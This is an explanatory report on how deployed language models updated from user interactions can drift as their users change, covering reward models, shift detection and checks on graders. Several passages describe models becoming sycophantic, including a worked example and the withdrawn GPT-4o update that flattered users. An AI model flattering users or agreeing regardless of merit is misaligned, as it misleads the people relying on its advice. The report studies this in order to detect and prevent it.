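# Drift in repeatedly fine-tuned AI models as their users change

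## How deployed models are updated, and what can shift

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text by predicting what should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text. Many developers continue training after release. They collect conversations between the model and its users, select or score them, train the model further on the result and release the new version, whose conversations are used in the next update. Over many updates the model's behaviour can drift. Its users and their requests also change, so a rule for choosing training material that suited earlier users may no longer suit current ones. There is little public evidence that a change of users has by itself made a deployed language model drift, but the mechanism is simple enough to work out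 in theory, and parts of it are visible in real products.

### The update loop

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes updating ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on several scores at once, each with its own weight.

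Such scores often come from a reward model, a separate model that learns from human judgments to score outputs. Usually, reviewers compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and its predicted chance that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it rises to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the reviewers' picks. The reward model can then rate far more answers than people could read. The judgments can also come from users instead of paid reviewers. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart emoji.

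Meta has also published an unusually full account of a whole loop in a deployed product. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe fifteen successive versions of a model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Somewhat simplified, one round goes like this:

1. The company releases a version and logs its conversations, which run to millions.
2. Software removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, prunes near-duplicates and samples the rest under quotas. No single character may supply more than 3% of the sample, for instance, and at least 10% must be opening turns.
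3. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices.
4. For each sampled request a model writes several new answers. The best-scoring one enters the training set if it clears a fixed threshold; otherwise the request contributes nothing.
5. The developers fine-tune on this set together with other data, then apply reinforcement learning against the reward model.
6. Candidates go through tests, the last of them an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version for a week while others keep the old one. If the results are good the new version replaces the old, and the next round begins.

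A training filter is any step that admits some interactions to training and discards others. This loop has one at step 2 and another at step 4. Nie and colleagues could set the quotas at step 2 to match current traffic or to meet targets fixed in advance. If the quotas match traffic, a change in the users carries over directly into the training data, whereas fixed targets keep much of that change out.

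Developers update deployed models at very different rates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the software company Cursor can ship a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year if it kept up that pace. At that rate, a bias too small to notice in one round of updates has many chances to accumulate.

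### What the loop selects for, and for whom

The criterion is the rule, score or trained grader that decides which outputs training reinforces or keeps. In Meta's loop it is mainly the reward model's score, together with the threshold, and in OpenAI's it is the weighted combination of signals. The intention is what the designers want the criterion to select for, as careful reviewers with full information would judge it. OpenAI states much of its intention in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of merit). No criterion captures such a document completely, so it only approximates the intention, more closely on some requests than on others.

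Companies also have different goals for their models, which affects what counts as going wrong. Nie and colleagues state that they want to increase how many users engage with their characters and how much. If their model becomes more engaging, the loop is working as intended, even if an outside critic objects to that goal. This account is instead concerned with cases where the loop departs from what its own designers wanted.

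The user population is the mix of people and requests a model serves in a given period. The mix represented in the criterion can be quite different. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a heart, and that the hearts clustered in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A criterion based on hearts therefore mostly reflects the people in those conversations.

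### Kinds of shift

In an input shift, the mix of requests changes but the right response to each request stays the same. If X is a request and Y is a good response to it, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose habits change with the seasons while fraudsters' methods stay the same. A bank's software then processes different purchases, but the signs of theft are unchanged. In a target shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, when the post office raises its prices, "How much is a stamp?" has a new right answer, even if the same people keep asking it.

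Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the correct output for a given input concept shift (or concept drift), though usage varies. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) applies "covariate drift" to any change in P(X), such as a change in the demographics of a firm's customers, and adds the word "pure" when P(Y|X) does not change. In this report, input shift means the pure kind. The two call for different remedies because reweighting old examples does not correct outdated answers. According to *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (2024), a developer can often deal with covariate shift by reweighting existing data, whereas concept drift calls for monitoring and for updating the model to the new pattern.

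Shifts also differ in their cause. An outside shift would happen even if the developer held the model back, just as a tax helpline gets busier before the filing deadline whoever answers the phone. A model-caused shift results from releasing the model, as when a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down a quiet street and makes it busy. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which turned model-caused shifts into a mathematical theory, lists traffic forecasts among its examples. If θ stands for the weights of the released model, D(θ) is the distribution of data that the developer meets after releasing it. Retraining on D(θ) gives new weights, and releasing those produces yet another distribution, so the developer soon has the same problem again, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) observes.

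The two distinctions are independent. For example, a chatbot known for warmth may attract people who want comfort, in which case the model has caused an input shift.

Any of these changes can produce criterion drift, a growing gap between what the criterion is intended to select and what it selects in practice. The gap can grow whether or not anyone changes the criterion, and even if everyone's idea of a good answer stays the same. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) uses the similar term "criteria drift" differently, for its finding that people revise their standards while grading a model's outputs, sometimes going back to change earlier grades.

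Meta's figures show that a reward model can become outdated within three months in a live product if it isn't retrained. Nie and colleagues trained one on judgments up to late September 2024, and it agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the September pairs. On three later batches, the last from the end of December, agreement was between 56% and 58%, where chance would give 50%. Retraining on newer judgments restored the accuracy. The requests, the models writing the answers and the product could all have changed between batches, so the drop cannot be attributed to the users alone.

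### An unchanged criterion that changes sides

Criterion drift can occur even when the criterion itself stays the same, as simple arithmetic with invented figures can show. Suppose a chatbot receives two kinds of request, work tasks and personal advice, and can answer in a candid style, which points out what is wrong, or an agreeable one, which supports whatever the user has said. The criterion is the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. On work tasks, users approve of candid answers 70% of the time and agreeable ones 60%. On personal advice, they approve of candid answers 65% of the time and agreeable ones 85%.

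If q is the share of requests that ask for advice and the model must use one style for everybody, the candid style earns 0.70(1 − q) + 0.65q, or 0.70 − 0.05q. The agreeable style earns 0.60(1 − q) + 0.85q, or 0.60 + 0.25q. The two are equal when 0.10 = 0.30q, or q = 1/3.

| Share of advice | Candid for all | Agreeable for all | Candid for work, agreeable for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.695 | 0.625 | 0.715 |
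| One third | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.750 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.775 |

The criterion selects candour when advice is a tenth of the traffic, but agreeableness when advice reaches half. The shift in inputs alone causes this change. Users' preferences are the same, and if the designers want candour on both kinds of request, so is the right response to each request. Worse, the developer's main metric, overall approval, rises from 0.695 under the old mix and style to 0.725 under the new ones. Meanwhile, approval among people with work tasks, who are still half the traffic, falls from 70% to 60%.

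The criterion conflicted with the intention from the start. Even when advice was only 10% of use, users gave agreeable advice a 20-point advantage, but advice was too rare for this to outweigh candour's 10-point advantage on work. Agreeableness gains the overall advantage once advice exceeds 10 / (10 + 20), or one third, of ratings. If agreeableness led by 40 points on advice, the threshold would be one fifth. Because the threshold is a share of ratings rather than requests, it also depends on who rates most often. If people asking for advice rated responses twice as often as people at work, advice would make up a third of the ratings when it was only a fifth of the requests.

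Experiments give some support to the direction of the advice figures. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, one on hypothetical quarrels and one on quarrels from the participants' own lives. In both, people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

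The effect has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for an accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary version, but a version instructed to be more sycophantic than usual scored no higher than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain also could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or its tone. The other half of the example, a preference for candour at work, is an assumption. Evidence from a deployed product does confirm that approval depends on the kind of request. When Han and colleagues trained a model to earn hearts, the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

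The assumption that the model has a single style matters just as much. A model that could treat the two kinds of request differently would behave as the table's last column describes, candid on work requests and agreeable on advice, whatever the mix, so it would have no switching point. It would already tell advice-seekers what they wanted to hear when they were 10% of the traffic, and growth in their numbers would only expose more people to the same fault. Real models can adapt their manner to the request, though imperfectly, so they would probably fall between the two cases, with some agreeableness on advice early on and some spillover into work as advice requests grow.

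Telling requests apart does not help, however, when users differ in ways their requests don't reveal. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less, and poorer students lose information they need. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives across the whole mix of people, a voting rule known as the Borda count. With only two answers, this is majority vote. If the other group becomes the majority, the ranking flips. The reward model cannot serve the two groups differently because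 its input does not show which group a user belongs to.

### Two opposite outcomes

The same loop can keep a model suited to its users. Jackson and colleagues report that after one round of A/B testing on Cursor's coding model, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The clearest demonstration is a simulation in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a small model a fixed set of planning puzzles, kept only the solutions that a checking program accepted, fine-tuned the model on those and repeated the process. Within five rounds, the number of puzzles solved had roughly tripled in two domains and quintupled in the third. The conditions were favorable, since the puzzles never changed and the program checked for exactly what the researchers wanted.

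Fine-tuning on the outputs users keep can also lead a model away from what its developers intended. In the same paper, Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on outputs that pass a filter pushes the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of one for each output kept and zero for each discarded. Users who share some answers and drop others therefore set an implicit reward, which the researchers warn, without having tested it, could work against a model's safety training. The best-known failure in a deployed product is the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. OpenAI says that far more people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice by then, but the company had also just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals, so the case cannot show what effect a change in users would have had if the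 reward signals had stayed the same.

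## Measuring how the users are changing

Outsiders cannot see a chatbot's traffic, so the best public evidence about its users comes from the companies that run it. ChatGPT is the best-documented case. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between 15 May 2024 and 26 June 2025. Software removed personal details and a language model then sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher read any of them. One label recorded whether a message was likely to be part of someone's job. The model's instructions included "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as non-work. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" is unclear by itself.

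In the week ending 26 June 2024, 53% of messages were unrelated to work. In the week ending 26 June 2025 the figure was 73%. Work use was growing too, from 213 million to 716 million messages a day, but non-work use grew from 238 million to 1.9 billion. The topics also changed, as these approximate shares show:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
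| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% |

The makeup of ChatGPT's users also changed. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same research, reports that among users with classifiable names, the share with typically feminine first names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. It also reports that, as of May 2025, growth in the lowest-income countries was more than four times as fast as in the highest-income ones. Chatterji and colleagues find the disproportionate growth in somewhat richer countries, those with a GDP per head of $10,000 to $40,000. Both comparisons use growth rates, and a high rate is easier to reach from a small base.

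OpenAI's later releases describe the same broadening, mostly without percentages. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people over 35 gained share in the first quarter and that the balance of work and non-work use followed past trends. By June, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English, according to *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, gives the latest user count as "more than 1 billion people" but does not say what period it covers. The July 2025 figure was 700 million a week.

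Use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, changed in a similar way over a shorter time. In its *Economic Index* report of March, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Outside the companies, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared 192 pairs of prompt collections and found larger-than-average differences over time, between user groups and between places. These observations of real use show that user populations change, but they don't show whether the change has made any model worse.

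### Newcomers or changed habits

A rise in personal requests can come from new users who differ from the old ones, or from old users who have changed what they ask. Suppose existing users' personal share goes from e₀ to e₁, newcomers' share is n, and newcomers send a fraction w of all requests in the second period. The overall share starts at e₀ and ends at (1 − w)e₁ + wn, so the change is

(e₁ − e₀) + w(n − e₁).

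The first term is the change among existing users, and the second is the change due to newcomers differing from them. In the two invented cases below, newcomers send 60% of requests and the overall share rises from 50% to 70%.

| | Mostly changed habits | Mostly newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users, before | 50% | 50% |
| Existing users, after | 67% | 55% |
| Newcomers | 72% | 80% |
| Overall, after | 70% | 70% |
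| Change among existing users | 17 points | 5 points |
| Added by newcomers | 0.6 × 5 = 3 points | 0.6 × 25 = 15 points |

In the right-hand case, a model that adapts to the new average moves away from people who still want nearly what they wanted before. The developer could see this by reporting results separately for old and new accounts. In the left-hand case, those results would differ little because both groups now ask for much the same things.

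A more general version works for groups that exist in both periods, such as countries. For each group, the developer multiplies the change in its share of traffic by its average rate of personal requests, multiplies the change in its rate by its average share, and then adds up these products across all groups. Demographers call this the Kitagawa decomposition.

Most of the shift in ChatGPT use came from users changing their habits. Chatterji and colleagues plotted the non-work share for all users and, separately, for those who had joined by the end of June 2024. The gap between the two lines is the newcomers' term in the formula, and it is very small. Later cohorts had a somewhat higher non-work share, but the share rose within every cohort, and the researchers attribute the fall in work's share mainly to this rise within cohorts.

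A cohort's figures can also change, however, because some members leave, even if the rest keep the same habits. If half of an old cohort's requests come from people whose use is 40% personal and half from people whose use is 60% personal, the cohort's figure is 50%. It rises to 60% if the first group leaves. Something similar may have happened with programmers. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help fell because programming moved to tools outside ChatGPT, and Anthropic describes coding work moving from Claude.ai to its developer platform. To separate departures from changed habits, a company has to follow the same accounts through both periods. OpenAI did this for its June 2026 release and found that after six months people sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Some of that growth may be a response to better models,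 which would make it a model-caused shift.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much different causes contributed to the 7-point rise in personal use on Claude.ai. In February, personal use made up 44% of conversations for the newest accounts and 38% for accounts a year old. If a fifth of all conversations had shifted from year-old accounts to new ones since November, personal use would have risen by 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 points. The fall in coursework probably contributed more. If coursework had dropped from 19% to 12% and other uses had kept their relative proportions, personal use would have risen from 35% to 38%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays, so some of the apparent change in users was likely to reverse when term began. Anthropic also notes that the comparison by account age is limited because the year-old accounts belong to people who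 stayed, and there is no data on what those who left would be asking now.

### Where usage figures mislead

In some categories, usage can shift more with the day of the week or the time of year than it does over a year of growth. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use accounts for around 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. A team that compared a Friday with a Saturday would see twice the rise in personal use that occurred between November and February. Comparing whole weeks removes this effect but not seasonal changes. Tax questions, for instance, were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May.

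Chatterji and colleagues left out business and education plans, people who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. For a team running an update loop, that last exclusion makes the sample more like the data that can enter training, but the updated model will also serve the people who opted out. OpenAI now publishes a regular series, which *Signals individual data* (2026) extends to September 2026. The series omits enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so a programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex disappears from it.

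The gender figures are inferred from first names. According to OpenAI's documentation for the first version of the series, a name counts only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender. The 52% therefore covers only people with clearly gendered names, and growth in a country where many names are ambiguous would barely affect it.

Most of the other figures depend on a classifier, whose error rates can change as the requests do. Suppose half of all requests are personal, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of these but mislabels 10% of work requests as personal. Its estimate of the personal share is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%, which happens to be the correct 50%. If users then bring a new kind of work that the classifier does not recognise, and its error rate on work requests doubles to 20%, the estimate rises to 55% although the true share has not changed. Error rates that stay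 constant hide part of a real change. With the original rates, a true rise from 50% to 75% would appear as a rise from 50% to 70%.

Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers against human judgments on up to 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a chatbot built on OpenAI's models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the work label, kappa was 0.83 between the classifier and the human majority, compared with 0.66 between one human and another. Agreement with the human majority was lower for the topic label, at 0.56, and only 0.14 for a label of whether the user seemed satisfied. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) dates the WildChat conversations to between April 2023 and May 2024, so almost all of them are older than the messages in the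 ChatGPT sample. Agreement on them therefore cannot show that the labels stayed accurate as use changed.

Applying a new classifier only to new requests creates a break in the series. As a precaution, researchers can keep a sample of old requests and run the same classifier over old and new together, with people checking a fresh batch from each period. Anthropic changed its data pipeline and added a classifier for its June report, which calls accurate classification of Claude's work "a moving target".

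Independent logs avoid reliance on the companies, but they can contain many automated conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined a later, larger version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations. It classed 39% of them as templated, meaning that at least 100 conversations in the collection began with exactly the same 500 characters. One common template set up a character named Zexy for a group chat in a game. Such conversations surged after September 2024, and the study's main analysis stops there. Without that cutoff, the output of a few automated scripts could look like a change in what people want.

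### Testing for input shift

The simplest direct test for a team with its own logs is to sort old and new requests into categories and compare each category's share. Half the sum of the absolute differences, called the total variation distance, measures the overall change. For the ChatGPT topics in the table above it is about 19%, meaning that at least that share of messages would have to change topic to turn the first mix into the second. A chi-squared test gives the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if both samples came from the same population.

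Category shares are easy to explain, but they miss changes within a category. In the scheme that Chatterji and colleagues used, "what should I do for my 10th anniversary?" and "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do" fall under the same label. If the second kind of question replaced the first, the shares would stay the same, but the risk that the model flatters the user would be much greater.

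A second method needs no categories. The team trains a classifier to tell old requests from new ones, using equal numbers of each, and tests it on requests held back from training. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 10,000 held-back requests, the standard error is half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 52% would be strong evidence of a shift. The team must keep all of a user's messages on the same side of the split between training and held-back data. Otherwise the classifier can learn to recognise individual users who happened to appear in one period, and score above 50% even if the population hasn't changed.

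The best possible classifier is right with probability ½ + ½ × the total variation distance. Given only the topics in the table, it could date a ChatGPT message to the correct summer at most 59.5% of the time. Even after a year of considerable change, most single messages could have come from either period. The team can often see what has changed by reading the requests that the classifier most confidently labels as new. The change is often trivial, such as the name of a new phone or a template that one customer's software sends thousands of times. The classifier may also be too weak to learn some differences, so accuracy near 50% does not prove that the requests are the same.

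Kernel two-sample tests skip the training. A kernel is a function k that scores how similar two requests are, usually by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents their meaning. The test statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If the average similarity is 0.40 among old requests, 0.42 among new ones and 0.35 between old and new, the statistic is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.12. To test whether that is more than chance, the team pools the requests, shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. If 1% of shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

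This test can miss a small group of unusual requests. Suppose 99% of new requests come from the old distribution and 1% from a different source. The squared discrepancy is then 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, of what it would be if all the new requests came from that source. A few thousand people in crisis could start using a large service without noticeably changing the discrepancy. The test will also miss a change in tone if its embeddings capture topic but not tone.

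There are many variants of the two-sample test. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the two samples and counts how many points from the reference sample have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. This test was competitive with kernel methods at detecting hallucinations and machine-written text, but those are different problems from detecting a change in users. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared detection methods on several datasets altered in known ways. Two-sample tests did best when a pre-trained classifier first reduced each example to a shorter summary. Training a classifier to separate old data from new helped more with describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful. These experiments predate modern chatbots, so their ranking is only a reasonable starting point for chat logs.

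### Whether a detected shift matters

With enough data, almost any two periods will show a statistically significant difference. OpenAI's public series began with 100,000 messages a month. Ignoring the noise OpenAI adds to protect privacy, two samples of that size are enough to make a change from 50% to 50.5% significant. A team that tests every week will also get some false alarms by chance.

The size of a shift is a poor guide to its importance. In the invented chatbot example, where the switching point is one third, a rise in advice from 10% to 30% of requests would not change which style won, but a further rise to 36% would. A shift's importance depends on whether the criterion and the intention disagree on the growing requests, and on how much weight those requests carry in training. A team should therefore measure the mix of requests in all traffic, among the answers that users rate,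 and in the data that passes the training filter.

ChatGPT's actual usage appears to have been far from that example. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages over the period. That is probably an underestimate, because the classifier assigned fewer messages than human judges did to the broader group containing this category, and because some personal advice falls under health or how-to questions, but it is still far below a third. At the volumes of June 2025, though, 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day, so the model could flatter a great many people even if they are too small a share of users to sway the average.

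A change in the mix of requests can also make a model look better when no answer has improved. Chatterji and colleagues estimated satisfaction from what users wrote next. Among interactions with a clear verdict, good ones outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, which includes small talk, role-play and personal reflection, and by 2.7 to one for technical help. In percentages, at least 87% were good for self-expression and 73% for technical help. If a tenth of all such interactions moved from technical help to self-expression, the overall share of good interactions would rise by about one and a half percentage points. The overall ratio on ChatGPT rose from about three to one in late 2024 to more than four to one by July 2025, while technical help was losing share. Better models may account for most of that rise, and the satisfaction labels agreed poorly with human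 judges. Still, a team should calculate satisfaction with the mix of requests held fixed before crediting an update with the improvement.

No test on requests can detect a target shift, since people still ask what a stamp costs in the same words after the price changes. Similarly, someone who has used a chatbot for six months may ask the same question they asked in their first week but now want a much shorter answer. An input shift, such as a burst of questions about stamps, might prompt someone to check the price, but prices can change without one. To find a target shift, a team needs to collect new judgments of what a good answer is and compare them with older judgments on the same requests.

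## Checking whether the criterion still measures the intention

Knowing that users have changed does not show whether the criterion still picks the answers its designers want. To find that out, a team needs careful people to judge real cases, so that it can compare their verdicts with the criterion's. The check has four steps:

1. Record every part of the criterion, including rubrics, grader versions, thresholds and the weight of each signal.
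2. Store an anchor set, a collection of cases with careful human verdicts, and rerun the criterion on it at every round.
3. At every round, draw fresh cases from each user group and have reviewers judge them without seeing the criterion's scores.
4. Compute how often the criterion and the reviewers agree, separately for each group.

The reviewers need the designers' guidelines and enough context to apply them. A panel that just picks the answer it prefers can share the criterion's faults, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also rated sycophantic answers higher. For the same reason, the agreement that Nie and colleagues measured at Meta shows only how well a reward model predicted annotators' choices, which may differ from what Meta's designers intended.

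### Recording the criterion

Some criteria are reward models, and others are model graders, which are general-purpose language models that score or judge an answer against a rubric (a written description of what counts as good). A model grader can change without the team deciding to change it, because its supplier may replace the model while the rubric and threshold stay the same.

Replacing the grader with a later version of the same model can greatly change its verdicts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Google's Gemini as reviewers of the same research papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points with Claude and 53 with Gemini, while rerunning the same version changed at most five verdicts. A training filter that kept whatever the grader accepted would have kept less than half as many papers after the switch.

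Newer versions are not always harsher. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had neighbouring versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. Changing versions replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, depending on the model.

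If all scores rise or fall together and the cases stay in the same order, the team can adjust the threshold. If the order changes, no adjustment of the old scores will recover the new ranking, so the team has to rescore its old cases. A version that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for that task, and Zhang and Yang advise withholding it.

Grades depend on the grading procedure as well as the model. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams that students take by chatting with a language model. The deployed grader, which marked the conversation piece by piece, gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. A different model that read each finished transcript under the same rubric gave it to 2. Repeating the transcript grading with the original model showed that the difference came from the procedure.

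A change that seems to improve a rubric still needs to be checked against human verdicts. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), short examples improved a grader's agreement with people, but having a language model expand and rephrase the rubric reduced it by 15–20%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made model graders agree more with one another but no more with people. Agreement among graders is therefore poor evidence that a rubric works.

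A grader may also largely ignore its rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the rubric, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs when Gemma was the grader and 32.2% when LLaMA was. A small language model wrote the reversed rubrics, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts. The team should keep the exact rubric on file, but it can learn what the grader rewards only by looking at its verdicts.

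### The anchor set

When a product's scores fall, either the product has got worse or the grader has become harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled. The current grader scores these cases repeatedly, mixed in with its ordinary work. Neither a decline in the product nor a change in its users can affect these cases, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels changes, the grader must have changed.

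Li tested this by replaying two collections of human-rated answers and swapping one version of Gemini for another partway through. The new version was slightly more lenient, by a few hundredths on most measures on a 0-to-1 scale. With 50 anchors, one after every 20 ordinary cases, the monitor detected the swap in only 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors, one after every five cases, it detected the swap in all 60 runs on general chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. A few dozen anchors may therefore reveal a large change but miss a small one.

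Checking more often raises the risk of false alarms. In Li's replay of the chatbot answers, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where the grader had not changed. Li instead keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each new anchor score multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 as long as the grader stays the same. If the grader never changes, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks.

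The anchors should include cases from every user group, especially ones where a tempting answer differs from a good one. The team also has to keep them out of training, or the criterion may memorize their verdicts. Even then, results on anchors may not carry over to live traffic. Zhang and Yang found the newer version of Gemma stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on their anchors, which included deliberately clean and deliberately flawed proposals. On a wider pool, it was stricter by only 0.11, a difference that could be due to chance.

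A more basic limit of anchors is that they cannot show how well a grader handles requests from new users. An unchanged grader will give much the same results on old cases even if half of its live traffic now consists of requests it handles badly, so detecting the problem requires fresh cases.

### Agreement by user group

Suppose a criterion agrees with careful reviewers on 90% of work tasks but only 60% of requests for advice. When advice is a tenth of the traffic, overall agreement is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60%, or 87%. When advice is half, it is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60%, or 75%. Neither the criterion nor its accuracy on either kind of request has changed, so the formula for splitting a change attributes the whole 12-point fall to the change in the mix of requests. This is still criterion drift, because the criterion now departs from the intention in 25% of cases instead of 13%.

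The overall figure can also hide a real decline. If advice fell from half of the traffic back to a tenth while agreement on work tasks dropped from 90% to 78%, overall agreement would rise slightly, from 75% to 76%. A team that watched only the total would think its criterion had improved.

Measuring each group separately requires enough cases from each. If requests for advice make up a tenth of the traffic, a random sample of 300 conversations would contain about 30 of them. With 60% agreement on 30 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. If the team instead draws 150 cases from each group, the range for advice narrows to between 52% and 68%. The team can still estimate overall agreement by weighting each group by its share of traffic. In a semi-synthetic test by Li, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall in quality in just one topic,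 at any sampling rate tried, whereas separate monitors for each topic could.

The direction of the disagreements matters too. Suppose the criterion's ranking differs from the reviewers' on 40 of 100 pairs of answers to requests for advice. If the criterion scored the more agreeable answer higher in 20 of those pairs and the more candid one higher in the other 20, the errors mostly add noise. If it scored the agreeable answer higher in 35, training will push the model towards agreeableness, even though the agreement rate is 60% in both cases.

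Netflix has described this kind of monitoring in a live product. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, used model graders to check the short texts that tell viewers why a title might suit them. Every week, at least three people judged each of about 300 texts, and the majority verdict was treated as correct. The sample included texts the graders had passed, sent back for revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer titles. On each measure, the grader had to score no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater, both overall and on new titles alone.

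No alarm went off during the five-week test, which involved tens of millions of people. That is reassuring for those five weeks but, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge, provides little evidence about a year. The graders also checked texts without training a model on them, so there was no update loop to amplify the graders' errors. The weekly reviews found problems that the agreement figures missed, such as texts that passed every required test but read oddly. Netflix keeps the data it uses to tune its graders current by adding the weekly cases to it. A team that does the same needs to set its anchors aside first.

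### When bad cases are rare

A criterion can have a high agreement rate even when most of its warnings are wrong. Suppose a safety classifier catches 95% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The table shows how its results for 100,000 conversations would change if bad ones became rarer.

| | 5% of traffic is bad | 0.5% of traffic is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad conversations | 5,000 | 500 |
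| Bad conversations flagged | 4,750 | 475 |
| Good conversations flagged | 950 | 995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.8% | 99.0% |

If a share p of conversations is bad, and the classifier catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of correct flags is cp / (cp + f(1 − p)). As p falls, false alarms eventually outnumber correct flags.

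This could happen simply because a product became popular with ordinary users. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so tracking it would not reveal the problem. If the training filter drops every flagged conversation, two-thirds of those it drops will now be harmless. Most of these harmless conversations could come from one group, such as nurses who ask about drug doses, and the next model would then learn less from them.

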